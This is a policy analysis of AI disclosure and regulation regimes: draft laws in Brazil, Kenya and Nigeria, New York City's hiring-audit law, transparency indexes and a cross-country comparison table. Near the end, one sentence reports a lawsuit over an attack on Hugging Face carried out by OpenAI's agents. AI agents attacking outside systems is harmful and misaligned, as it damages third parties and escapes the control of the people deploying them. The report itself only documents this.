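On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for AI regulations. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reported that it would cover deepfakes, cybersecurity and harm from algorithms. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reported that Vaishnaw doubted a law alone could regulate AI and expected industry to do much of the work. He also announced that only companies on an approved list could bid for government AI projects. The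 list could give the state real influence over its suppliers, even if the guidelines remain voluntary for everyone else.

The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments. The committee had judged a separate law unnecessary based on its assessment of the risks in 2025, and the ministry now has to reassess those risks.

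## Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria: draft laws in countries that import most of their AI

Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have each drafted a broad AI law, a step India has so far avoided. None of the drafts had become law by early December 2026. Most of the AI people use in these countries runs on models from American or Chinese companies, so when a system harms someone in Nairobi or São Paulo, the documents needed to explain the failure are usually abroad.

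### Where the bills stand

| Country | Bill | Latest known step | Steps that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Senate passed it in December 2024; a committee of the Chamber of Deputies had issued no opinion by 5 November 2026 | Committee, full Chamber, Senate again if the text changes, president |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | Senate committee advised against it on 7 October 2026 | Remaining Senate stages, National Assembly, president |
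| Nigeria | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | Still a draft at the end of July 2026 | Both houses, president |

Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, received the bill in March 2025 and gave it to a special committee. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), the Chamber's page names Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the deputy responsible for drafting the committee's opinion. He had held that role for more than 17 months without filing the opinion. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. The text was still unfinished and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate, so an agreement beforehand would save time. By July the vote had been delayed until after the October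 elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported.

Deputies have been quicker with other technology bills. On 3 December the Chamber approved rules on competition in digital markets by 311 votes to 160, and the bill now goes to the Senate (*Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais*, 2026). It would let the competition authority, Cade, make the largest platforms disclose how they rank search results and process data (Último Segundo, *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs*, 2026). A separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, with duties on transparency, human review and audits, passed one committee in June (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

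In Kenya, Senator Karen Nyamu's bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026. The Senate's technology committee was due to report by 2 May, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), but did not report until October. It advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill and to wait for a national AI policy before legislating. The Senate listed the bill for second reading on 26 November and had not published the outcome by 1 December, according to Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026). The committee's advice does not end the bill, but the bill has poor prospects without the committee's support.

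Nigeria's bill covers electronic transactions and online public services as well as AI. Lawmakers had hoped to pass it by the end of March 2026, but Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July, still described Nigeria as drafting its rules.

### What the Brazilian bill would require

The text the Senate passed would give people a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Anyone affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation of its decision, contest it, and have a person review it. High-risk uses include recruitment, student selection, medical diagnosis and the administration of justice. A job applicant rejected by software could therefore ask why, and then request a human decision. Under South Korea's Act, the notice about the software may go only to the employer that bought it.

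Companies would have to assess the impact of each high-risk system, describing the risks to people's rights and the measures to reduce them. They would publish the conclusions, minus trade secrets, and the supervising authority would keep the published documents in a public database. The EU's rights assessment goes mainly to a regulator, so Brazilian journalists and campaigners would often have access to more information than European ones.

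Developers of general-purpose models would have to assess the expected risks before release. If a model posed systemic risk, the developer would also have to document its tests, its safeguards and the risks that remained. Companies would have to tell the authority about serious security incidents, including those that threaten life, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights.

Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate enforcement and work with sector regulators such as the central bank. Fines could reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. The ANPD could also suspend a system, which would deter a large company more than a fine.

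Article 80 of the bill would delay most of the law, including most of these protections, until 730 days after publication. A law published in mid-2027 would therefore mostly apply from mid-2029.

### Copyright and scope

Copyright is one of the bill's main points of contention. Article 62 of the Senate text requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, much as EU law does. Article 65 goes further and requires them to pay the rights holders. The parties could negotiate individually or collectively, and the payment would depend on the size of the company and the effect on competition with the original work. Article 64 lets rights holders refuse the use of their work, except for non-commercial research and similar uses by bodies such as universities and libraries.

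Requiring AI companies to pay for content would give Brazilian writers and news publishers a share of the value those companies draw from their work. The Rio Times notes that it is not settled whether the bill applies to US developers. If it covered only training done in Brazil, it could burden Brazilian start-ups and leave their largest competitors unaffected.

News publishers are already suing Meta under existing law in a São Paulo court, which has issued an injunction. Brazil's national newspaper association, ANJ, says the court saw signs of copyright infringement and abuse of contract. The court can settle that dispute, but it would not give authors in general a list of the works a company had used.

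The other dispute is about which systems count as high-risk. Before the Senate vote, supporters agreed to remove social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. This made the bill easier to pass, but it exempted the AI systems that many Brazilians use most often from the strictest duties. The Chamber could put them back, but the Senate would then have to vote again.

### Audits that already apply in Brazilian courts

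Brazil's judges have had binding AI rules since July 2025. The National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution applies to tools that courts build and tools they buy.

Suppose a state court wants software that reads case files and assesses the evidence:

1. The court classifies the tool by risk. Software that assesses evidence is high-risk, while software that transcribes hearings is low-risk. The resolution bans some tools outright, such as those that predict from personal traits whether someone will commit a crime.
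2. Because the tool is high-risk, the court has to assess its impact and then audit and monitor it regularly.
3. The court registers the tool on Sinapses, the judiciary's national platform for AI.
4. A judge who uses the tool must check its output and remains responsible for the decision.

Under a further rule, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may decide whether to say so in the text, so the person who lost the case may never learn of it. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically so that auditors can find it later.

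The council could impose audits before Congress did because it already supervises everyone who has to comply and can order a court to hand over its records. It has no such authority over a foreign company that supplies the model, but a court can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not provide the documents an audit needs. Only organisations that sign contracts have this bargaining power, so it does not help a person who uses the same company's chatbot at home.

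The weak point is the first step, where the court classifies its own tool. A court that wrongly put an evidence tool in the low-risk class would avoid the audits until somebody noticed. The EU has a similar problem with companies that exempt themselves from its high-risk rules.

### A commissioner for Kenya

Kenya's bill would create an independent Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The Public Service Commission would propose three candidates, and the president would appoint one with Parliament's approval. The president could also remove the commissioner on a minister's recommendation, for reasons such as incompetence, which would limit the commissioner's independence.

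The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk, as the EU does. The high-risk level would cover systems used in health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Before using such a system, providers and deployers would have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights, and they would have to keep records of its data. The commissioner would also run a public register of high-risk systems.

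The digest mentions no licensing scheme or accredited private auditors. The commissioner's own staff would carry out the audits, which avoids the conflict of interest that worries Californian legislators but leaves all the auditing to a new office.

*Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a bill that would require all providers and deployers, whatever the risk level, to disclose what their system is for, how automated it is, and what they have done about bias. The bill would also give people a right to a plain-language explanation and human review, and require chatbots to identify themselves.

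Kenya's draft law sets criminal penalties. Using a high-risk system without the required assessment could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Failing to disclose could bring a fine of up to 1 million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty. These penalties would hardly affect a large foreign company, but a founder in Nairobi could go to prison for failing to complete an assessment or make a disclosure.

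### Who answers for an imported model

Lyla Latif (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Nairobi, finds in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that this difference between local and foreign companies appears throughout the bill. Latif gives the example of a Kenyan hospital that uses AI to help with diagnosis. An American company may have trained the model and then refined it on servers in Ireland, and a Kenyan firm may connect it to the hospital through a cloud provider incorporated in the Netherlands. If the model makes a mistake that injures a patient, the bill makes the Kenyan deployer liable but places no duties on the company that chose the training data and designed the model.

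The law firm Bowmans' *Kenya* (2026) describes the bill's reach differently, as covering any business that operates AI systems in Kenya, including multinational and cross-border ones. Both descriptions can be correct. A foreign company that offers its own chatbot to Kenyans may well be a provider under the bill, but one that only supplies the model inside a Kenyan firm's product is harder to reach. Latif adds that the commissioner's powers, such as entering premises and demanding records, depend on there being somebody in Kenya to inspect.

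Local firms may also be unable to comply. Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, points out that Kenyan developers cannot produce records for models they did not build, yet they would face criminal penalties. For example, a start-up that adapts an open model to help farmers predict their yields cannot know what data the original developer used to train it.

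Latif proposes that foreign providers of AI for high-risk uses should register with the commissioner, supply technical documentation and submit to assessments. She cites as precedent Kenya's 2020 digital service tax, which applied to foreign companies with no office in the country because they earned money from Kenyan users. The comparison is useful for the legal principle, but documents are harder to collect than tax because a regulator cannot estimate how a model was tested the way a tax office can estimate a company's sales.

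A company that has already written the technical documentation the EU requires could send a copy to Kenya at little cost. But Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI companies can cheaply follow two standards at once, because the model stays the same and only the paperwork changes from market to market. If so, the company also loses little by sending Kenya nothing, unless Kenyan law or a large Kenyan customer requires the documents.

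### Nigeria's digital economy bill

According to press reports from January 2026, Nigeria's bill would treat AI in finance, public administration, surveillance and automated decision-making as high-risk. Developers of such systems would have to submit an annual impact assessment covering risks, safeguards and performance. Officials could demand information, issue directives, and suspend or restrict a system they considered unsafe.

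Schwab and colleagues count the duties that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting for providers among the most demanding in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Nigeria, for example, would require an annual assessment. Most rules elsewhere require an assessment before release or after a major change, but a yearly one would also catch a system that gets worse as the people using it change.

Fines could reach 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of the provider's annual gross revenue from Nigeria. A company earning $50 million in the country could owe $1 million under the percentage limit. But a company with no Nigerian subsidiary may not publish its Nigerian revenue, so officials would need its cooperation to calculate the fine.

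### When the company has no local office

All three countries have already had to deal with foreign technology companies under other laws.

In August 2024 the social network X closed its office in Brazil and refused to name a legal representative there. A Supreme Court judge ordered the service blocked nationwide. Within six weeks X had appointed a representative and paid its fines, and the court restored access. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that internet services operating in Brazil must keep an office and a representative there. That should give the ANPD a local contact for most companies that offer a chatbot to Brazilians.

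Nigeria's competition and consumer authority fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over its handling of WhatsApp users' data, after investigating for more than three years with the data protection regulator. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta had warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, which would have hurt millions of users and the small businesses that advertise on them. Meta stayed, but a smaller country might back down rather than risk a withdrawal.

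In August 2023, Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-rights organisation, brought a case, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya.

In each case the state could block a service, impose a fine or order a company to delete data. These powers work best against companies that deal directly with the public or collect its data. Regulators would find it hard to use them to get a test report from a developer whose model runs inside another firm's product, or whose open model anyone can download. The most realistic way to get one is through the local bank, hospital or ministry that buys the product, which can ask for documents before it signs a contract.

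### Staff and money

Brazil is the best placed of the three to enforce an AI law. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, has been working since 2020. In September 2025 the government turned it into a regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist posts. But the agency has also taken on enforcing a new law on children's safety online, so it would have to divide its staff between that law and AI. It has relevant experience, having ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the order in August after Meta agreed to tell users more about this use and make it easier to object.

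Kenya's bill would fund the commissioner through Parliament, grants and donations, and funds that the office itself receives, but it doesn't specify an amount. The digest gives no staff numbers either. Latif calls this "entirely inadequate" for an office that would audit systems across the economy, investigate complaints, supervise trials of new products and run national education programmes. She wants a guaranteed share of the technology sector's revenue. Donations carry a further risk because AI companies are among the organisations most able to fund an AI regulator.

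Kenya's record with its existing plans gives little reason for confidence. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* reports that the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated allocation for the National AI Strategy, which was launched in March 2025 and needs about 152 billion shillings ($1.2 billion) over five years. The commissioner's office would also have to share its work with the separate regulators for data protection, banking, insurance and communications, and Latif finds no procedure in the bill for settling its conflicts with them.

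The agency behind Nigeria's bill, the National Information Technology Development Agency, has long drawn money from a levy on the profits of larger companies, a steadier source than donations. But steady funding does not guarantee staff who can tell whether an impact assessment is honest, and Nigeria would be competing for them with employers in Europe and the United States.

### The African Union's strategy

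The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, covers 2025 to 2030 and is not binding. It gives as much attention to the benefits of AI as to the risks, and includes plans for skills, data, computing power and investment. It advises governments to apply existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and to change them or add new ones where they find gaps.

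Kenya's bill moves to a new regulator faster than this advice suggests. The Data Protection Commissioner, by contrast, has taken the route the strategy recommends. In July 2026 the office published draft guidance on how the Data Protection Act applies to AI, including automated decisions, bias and data breaches. The Act already gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by machines, but it does not help much when a system harms someone without using their personal data, for example by giving a farmer bad advice about pesticides.

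The strategy could help more with bargaining than with drafting. Latif concedes that Kenya alone lacks the EU's leverage because its market, unlike the EU's, is small enough for companies to abandon. If a number of African states asked foreign developers for the same documents in the same format, the companies would lose more by refusing and spend less on complying. No African body has the authority to make that request for all these states, so each government would have to adopt it in its own law.

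### Too soon or overdue

Opponents of Kenya's bill say it would impose EU-style costs on a country without the EU's resources. *Kenya's AI Bill must encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, an opinion article in The Standard, argues that a start-up predicting crop yields does not pose the same risks as a multinational deploying facial recognition across continents. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the Senate committee found the fines, criminal liability and continuing duties too heavy for a young sector and feared they would drive local developers out. *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, by CIPIT, Strathmore University's technology law centre, asks whether an existing body such as the data protection office could do the commissioner's job.

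John Kiarie, who chairs the National Assembly's communications committee, argues for patience for a different reason. He told Ugandan lawmakers that laws written around a single technology soon become outdated. Radio Generation's *Kenya, Uganda lawmakers seek new approach to regulating AI* reports that he gave the example of M-Pesa, the mobile-money service. Nobody knew at first whether it was a bank or a telecoms service, so regulators set temporary limits, which he called "riverbanks", and watched how it developed.

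Latif thinks a law is necessary now, although she criticises this one. Mobile lenders in Kenya already use algorithms to decide within moments who gets a loan and at what price. The central bank's rules for digital lenders recognise these algorithms but do not regulate how they decide. A person refused credit because of a postal address has suffered a civil wrong rather than a crime, so the bill's criminal penalties would not compensate them. Latif wants people to be able to sue, and she wants the company to have to prove that it met its obligations.

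Others support the bill more fully. In *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, Joseph Onyango (2026) of Strathmore University compares it with nine global standards and finds strong alignment. This is a weak answer to critics who object to those foreign standards. Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must answer for the decisions they make with algorithms. iAfrica reports that in February the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition over the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI, which the petitioners said threatens privacy and equality.

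Brazilians are similarly divided. The National Confederation of Industry has warned that heavy rules would hold back Brazilian companies, while the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of digital-rights groups, has campaigned for Congress to pass the bill.

The critics are right about the burden in Kenya's bill, especially the duty on small firms to keep records about models they did not make, but much of that burden comes from particular clauses. Solving the lending problem requires a right to an explanation and someone to enforce it, and the central bank and the data protection office could do much of this without a new commissioner. Latif's proposal that public bodies publish a list of the AI systems they use would cost little and would not require foreign companies to cooperate. Waiting for the national policy would delay these measures too, unless ministers separate them from the rest.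 The draft policy itself proposes telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

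## What studies find about the effect of disclosure duties

Most of the laws described so far are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The compulsory AI disclosure rule with the longest record is New York City's Local Law 144, a narrower law on hiring software. Researchers have mainly scored what AI developers published before the new laws applied, and they have tested content labels in experiments.

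This research points to three common reasons why disclosure fails. A company may decide that the rule does not cover it, publish text too vague to check, or file documents that nobody with power reads.

### Employers that decide they are not covered

Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants in New York City have had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum ratio and relies on publicity, in the hope that applicants will avoid biased employers and employers will choose fairer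 tools.

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13 (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Many employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about other parts of the job market. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

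The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges whether it uses a tool in one of these ways, so two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of 26 firms that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others were required to.

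Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad result. An audit with a ratio below 0.8 could help a regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's penalties. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues conclude that employers may be publishing mainly good results, but cannot prove it with their data.

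The one clear change in conduct researchers found was that an employer that uses automated hiring tools elsewhere said it had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply. It is unknown whether its hiring there became fairer, because nobody audits human recruiters.

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the content of all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report said more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, so these figures do not show how many companies failed to comply.

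Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a large difference. Suppose another 25 applicants in the example above left the question about sex blank, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The true ratio would be 0.64 instead of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that many tools could fall below the 0.8 line.

### Audits that the regulator barely checked

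The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

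The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and will route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had made algorithmic decisions an early focus. The department did little with the audits in the law's first two years, but these changes may make them matter more in future.

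### What model developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of openness among AI developers. Its team scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition and compares them with those of the first two.

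| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports, or the team's own research for six companies |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new method, in which researchers asked companies for reports. In response, companies published new information on an average of about 17 questions. Some also set up internal procedures for answering, so the index changed company conduct somewhat, even though it had no legal force.

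The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added questions on new subjects and made several existing ones stricter. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and xAI and Midjourney received the lowest score, 14. But new entrants do not explain why Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

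The index mostly measures voluntary disclosure, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect after the third edition came out. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, mainly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. More open companies may have been more willing to sign, so this does not show that the Code made them more open.

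Commercial pressure may also affect how much companies disclose. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask for documentation before signing a contract. Wan and colleagues do not expect the market to improve disclosure on many of the weakest subjects, and suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

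### Frameworks too vague to check

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could close much of the gap.

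For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Outsiders can hardly ever show that a company has broken a promise to consider a pause, unlike a promise to pause if a test gives a certain result. Many frameworks also set limits on risk with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the 12 frameworks earned no points for involving internal auditors.

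Stelling and colleagues did not assess the frameworks against SB 53 or the EU Code, so their scores do not measure legal compliance. A company could satisfy either set of rules with a framework that would do badly by the standards of a nuclear power station. The researchers scored written promises rather than what companies did, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

Some evidence suggests that approaching legal deadlines led companies to publish more. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines came closer. But it judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.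 The timing suggests that the laws had an effect, but the companies also had other reasons to revise their frameworks, such as more capable models.

SB 53's initial effect was probably limited because the largest companies already had the documents it requires. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told reporters that the companies it would cover were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). The main change is that companies must now, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, follow what they publish. This gives them a reason to avoid precise promises, which are easier to enforce.

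There is less research on whether companies keep their safety promises. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. This may be because outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot inspect a company's security.

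### Whether labels change what people believe

The EU, China, South Korea and India require labels on some AI-generated content. Experiments suggest that labels can make people more doubtful of what they read, but do not necessarily make it less persuasive.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

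*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults, who rated a text as less accurate when it had an AI label. The label had little effect on the other responses measured, and it made no significant difference whether the text argued for one side or gave both. The label reduced perceived accuracy less among people whom the researchers had first made more aware that AI can write text. Labels may therefore affect readers less as AI text becomes familiar.

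The wording of a label can also matter. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, reviews earlier experiments. In one, participants understood that "AI generated" described how the content was made, but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that it was intended to mislead. Another compared ten label designs, all of which led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. Trust in the label varied with the design, but none of the labels changed how much people engaged with the content. In a third, labels reduced belief in AI-generated images, but every image was misleading, so the experiment could not show whether labels also make people doubt honest ones.

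These findings are a weak argument against labelling deepfakes, because most of the research concerns written text, where an argument may be sound whoever or whatever wrote it. If a video shows a minister taking a bribe, it matters whether the event took place, and a label could tell viewers that it did not. The experiments are more relevant to labels on ordinary text, such as a chatbot's answers in China, because those labels tell readers how the text was produced but not whether it is true.

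### Seeing inside a system and holding someone to account

The scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued more generally in 2018 that seeing inside a system is not the same as holding someone to account for it, because the people who receive the information may have no power to act. An organisation can also publish so much that the important facts are hard to find. Transparency rules often expect individuals to find, understand and use information, but few have the time or knowledge to do so.

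Job applicants in New York City had trouble finding, understanding and acting on the disclosures. Cornell students who failed to find a document had often clicked through 17 or more pages. None of the audits they did find explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Even applicants who understood the figures could not sue under the city law, and employers did not have to offer a human review unless another law required it.

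In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules do not say whether an audit should cover only the hiring tool or the whole hiring decision. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and which evidence to collect. If a tool ranks men and women equally but a manager then interviews only the men, an audit of the tool alone will find nothing wrong.

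Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, and the law also prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An Illinois worker who learns that a tool disadvantages women can therefore point to a breach of the law, whereas the New York City law requires only that the employer report the result.

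### Evidence for later rules and lawsuits

Supporters of disclosure laws reply that the main benefit of these laws comes later, when lawmakers and courts use the disclosed evidence. Ziosi and her co-authors write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in US regulation of advanced AI.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure can help people check enforcement and inform later laws. Because New York City employers had to publish their audits, the Comptroller's staff could recheck the department's work, and Gerchick and colleagues could recommend improvements for future laws. They suggest a central public archive, a standard format and a duty to preserve old audits, since some employers had replaced theirs with new ones. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers also drew on the first edition of the Transparency Index for the EU's transparency rules on general-purpose models.

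Disclosure can also help people bring lawsuits. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if no discrimination was intended. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers that it is risky to keep using a tool when data show such an effect. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after the company publicly described what its agents had done.

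But the prospect of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to disclose. Where employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as in New York City, those with the worst results gain the most by deciding that it does not. Lawmakers could protect companies that report, as Australia's joint committee has proposed for incidents, though this would somewhat disadvantage victims. They could also give companies less choice about whether they are covered. SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds do this better than the city's definition of a hiring tool, although outsiders cannot easily check a company's training compute.

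Another objection is that waiting for evidence has drawbacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, and quotes the leaders of the expert group that devised California's approach as saying in 2025 that evidence of risks from biological and other weapons and from loss of control had grown within months. The two positions are compatible if lawmakers set a date to review what they have learned and add requirements where the evidence supports them. Without such a review, known problems can go unaddressed. In New York City, researchers described null compliance in 2024, but the department agreed to improve its enforcement only after the Comptroller's audit in December 2025.

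## What the regimes share and where they part

Few of these regimes have run long enough to compare by results, so the table below compares their texts on the five questions from the first section. The rows for Australia, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria describe proposals that are not yet binding.

| Regime and status | Who discloses | What | To whom | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
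| EU AI Act (in force; high-risk duties from December 2027) | Model providers, with extra duties above 10^25 operations; providers and deployers of some systems | Training-data summaries, risk assessments, incidents, AI notices | Public, users, business customers, AI Office | Mostly the company; AI Office can test models | Fines up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
| California (in force), New York (from January 2027), Illinois (signed) | Developers above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents | Public; state offices | The company; in Illinois also an outside auditor from 2028 | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
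| US federal government (voluntary) | Companies that agree to | Early access to models | Federal testers | Federal testers | None |
| China (in force) | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Security assessments, test questions, AI labels | Cyberspace Administration; users see labels | The company, then officials | No launch without filing; suspension |
| South Korea (in force; no fines before late January 2027) | Businesses offering generative or high-impact AI; developers of the largest models | AI notices, safety measures, risk assessments | Users, public, ministry | The company; ministry can inspect | Fines up to 30 million won; suspension |
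| Japan (in force, without penalties) | Businesses that follow the guidelines | Information on risks and outputs | Users; government on request | The company | Possible publicity |
| United Kingdom (no AI statute) | Developers, by agreement; government departments | Access to models; records of algorithms | AI Security Institute; public | AI Security Institute | None under AI law |
| Australia (bill due in 2027) | Frontier companies, not yet defined | Safety frameworks, incidents | Public, new regulator | Independent evaluators | Penalties not yet set |
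| India (labels in force; guidelines voluntary) | Platforms and tools that make or carry synthetic media | Labels | Users | The platform | Loss of legal immunity |
| Brazil (bill) | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems; model developers | Impact assessments, explanations, incidents | Public, affected people, data protection authority | The company; the authority | Fines up to 50 million reais; suspension |
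| Kenya (bill) | Providers and deployers | Purpose, level of automation, work on bias | Users, AI commissioner | The company; the commissioner | Fines, prison |
| Nigeria (bill) | Developers of high-risk systems | Yearly impact assessment | Regulator | The company; the regulator | Fines up to 10 million naira or 2% of local revenue; suspension |

In most of the regimes in the table, the company checks itself first, and sometimes nobody else does. Among the regimes in force, only China makes official tests a normal step before launch. The EU's AI Office may test a model but doesn't have to. In the last column, the power to take a product off the market matters more than the size of the fines. Authorities in the EU, China and South Korea have that power, while California can only seek financial penalties under SB 53.

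### Four shared measures for frontier models

The regimes look most alike in their rules on the most capable models. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six US state bills and laws (including the vetoed SB 1047), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. Under all nine, the developer adopts a safety framework, assesses the risks of its models, takes steps to reduce those risks, and publishes the framework, often with redactions. All but Anthropic's proposal also require or promise security measures, such as protection for model weights.

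The nine differ over what these measures apply to:

- **Who has duties.** California, New York and a Massachusetts bill put duties only on developers. Illinois and a Michigan bill also cover outside evaluators, and the EU has light duties for companies that retrain someone else's model.
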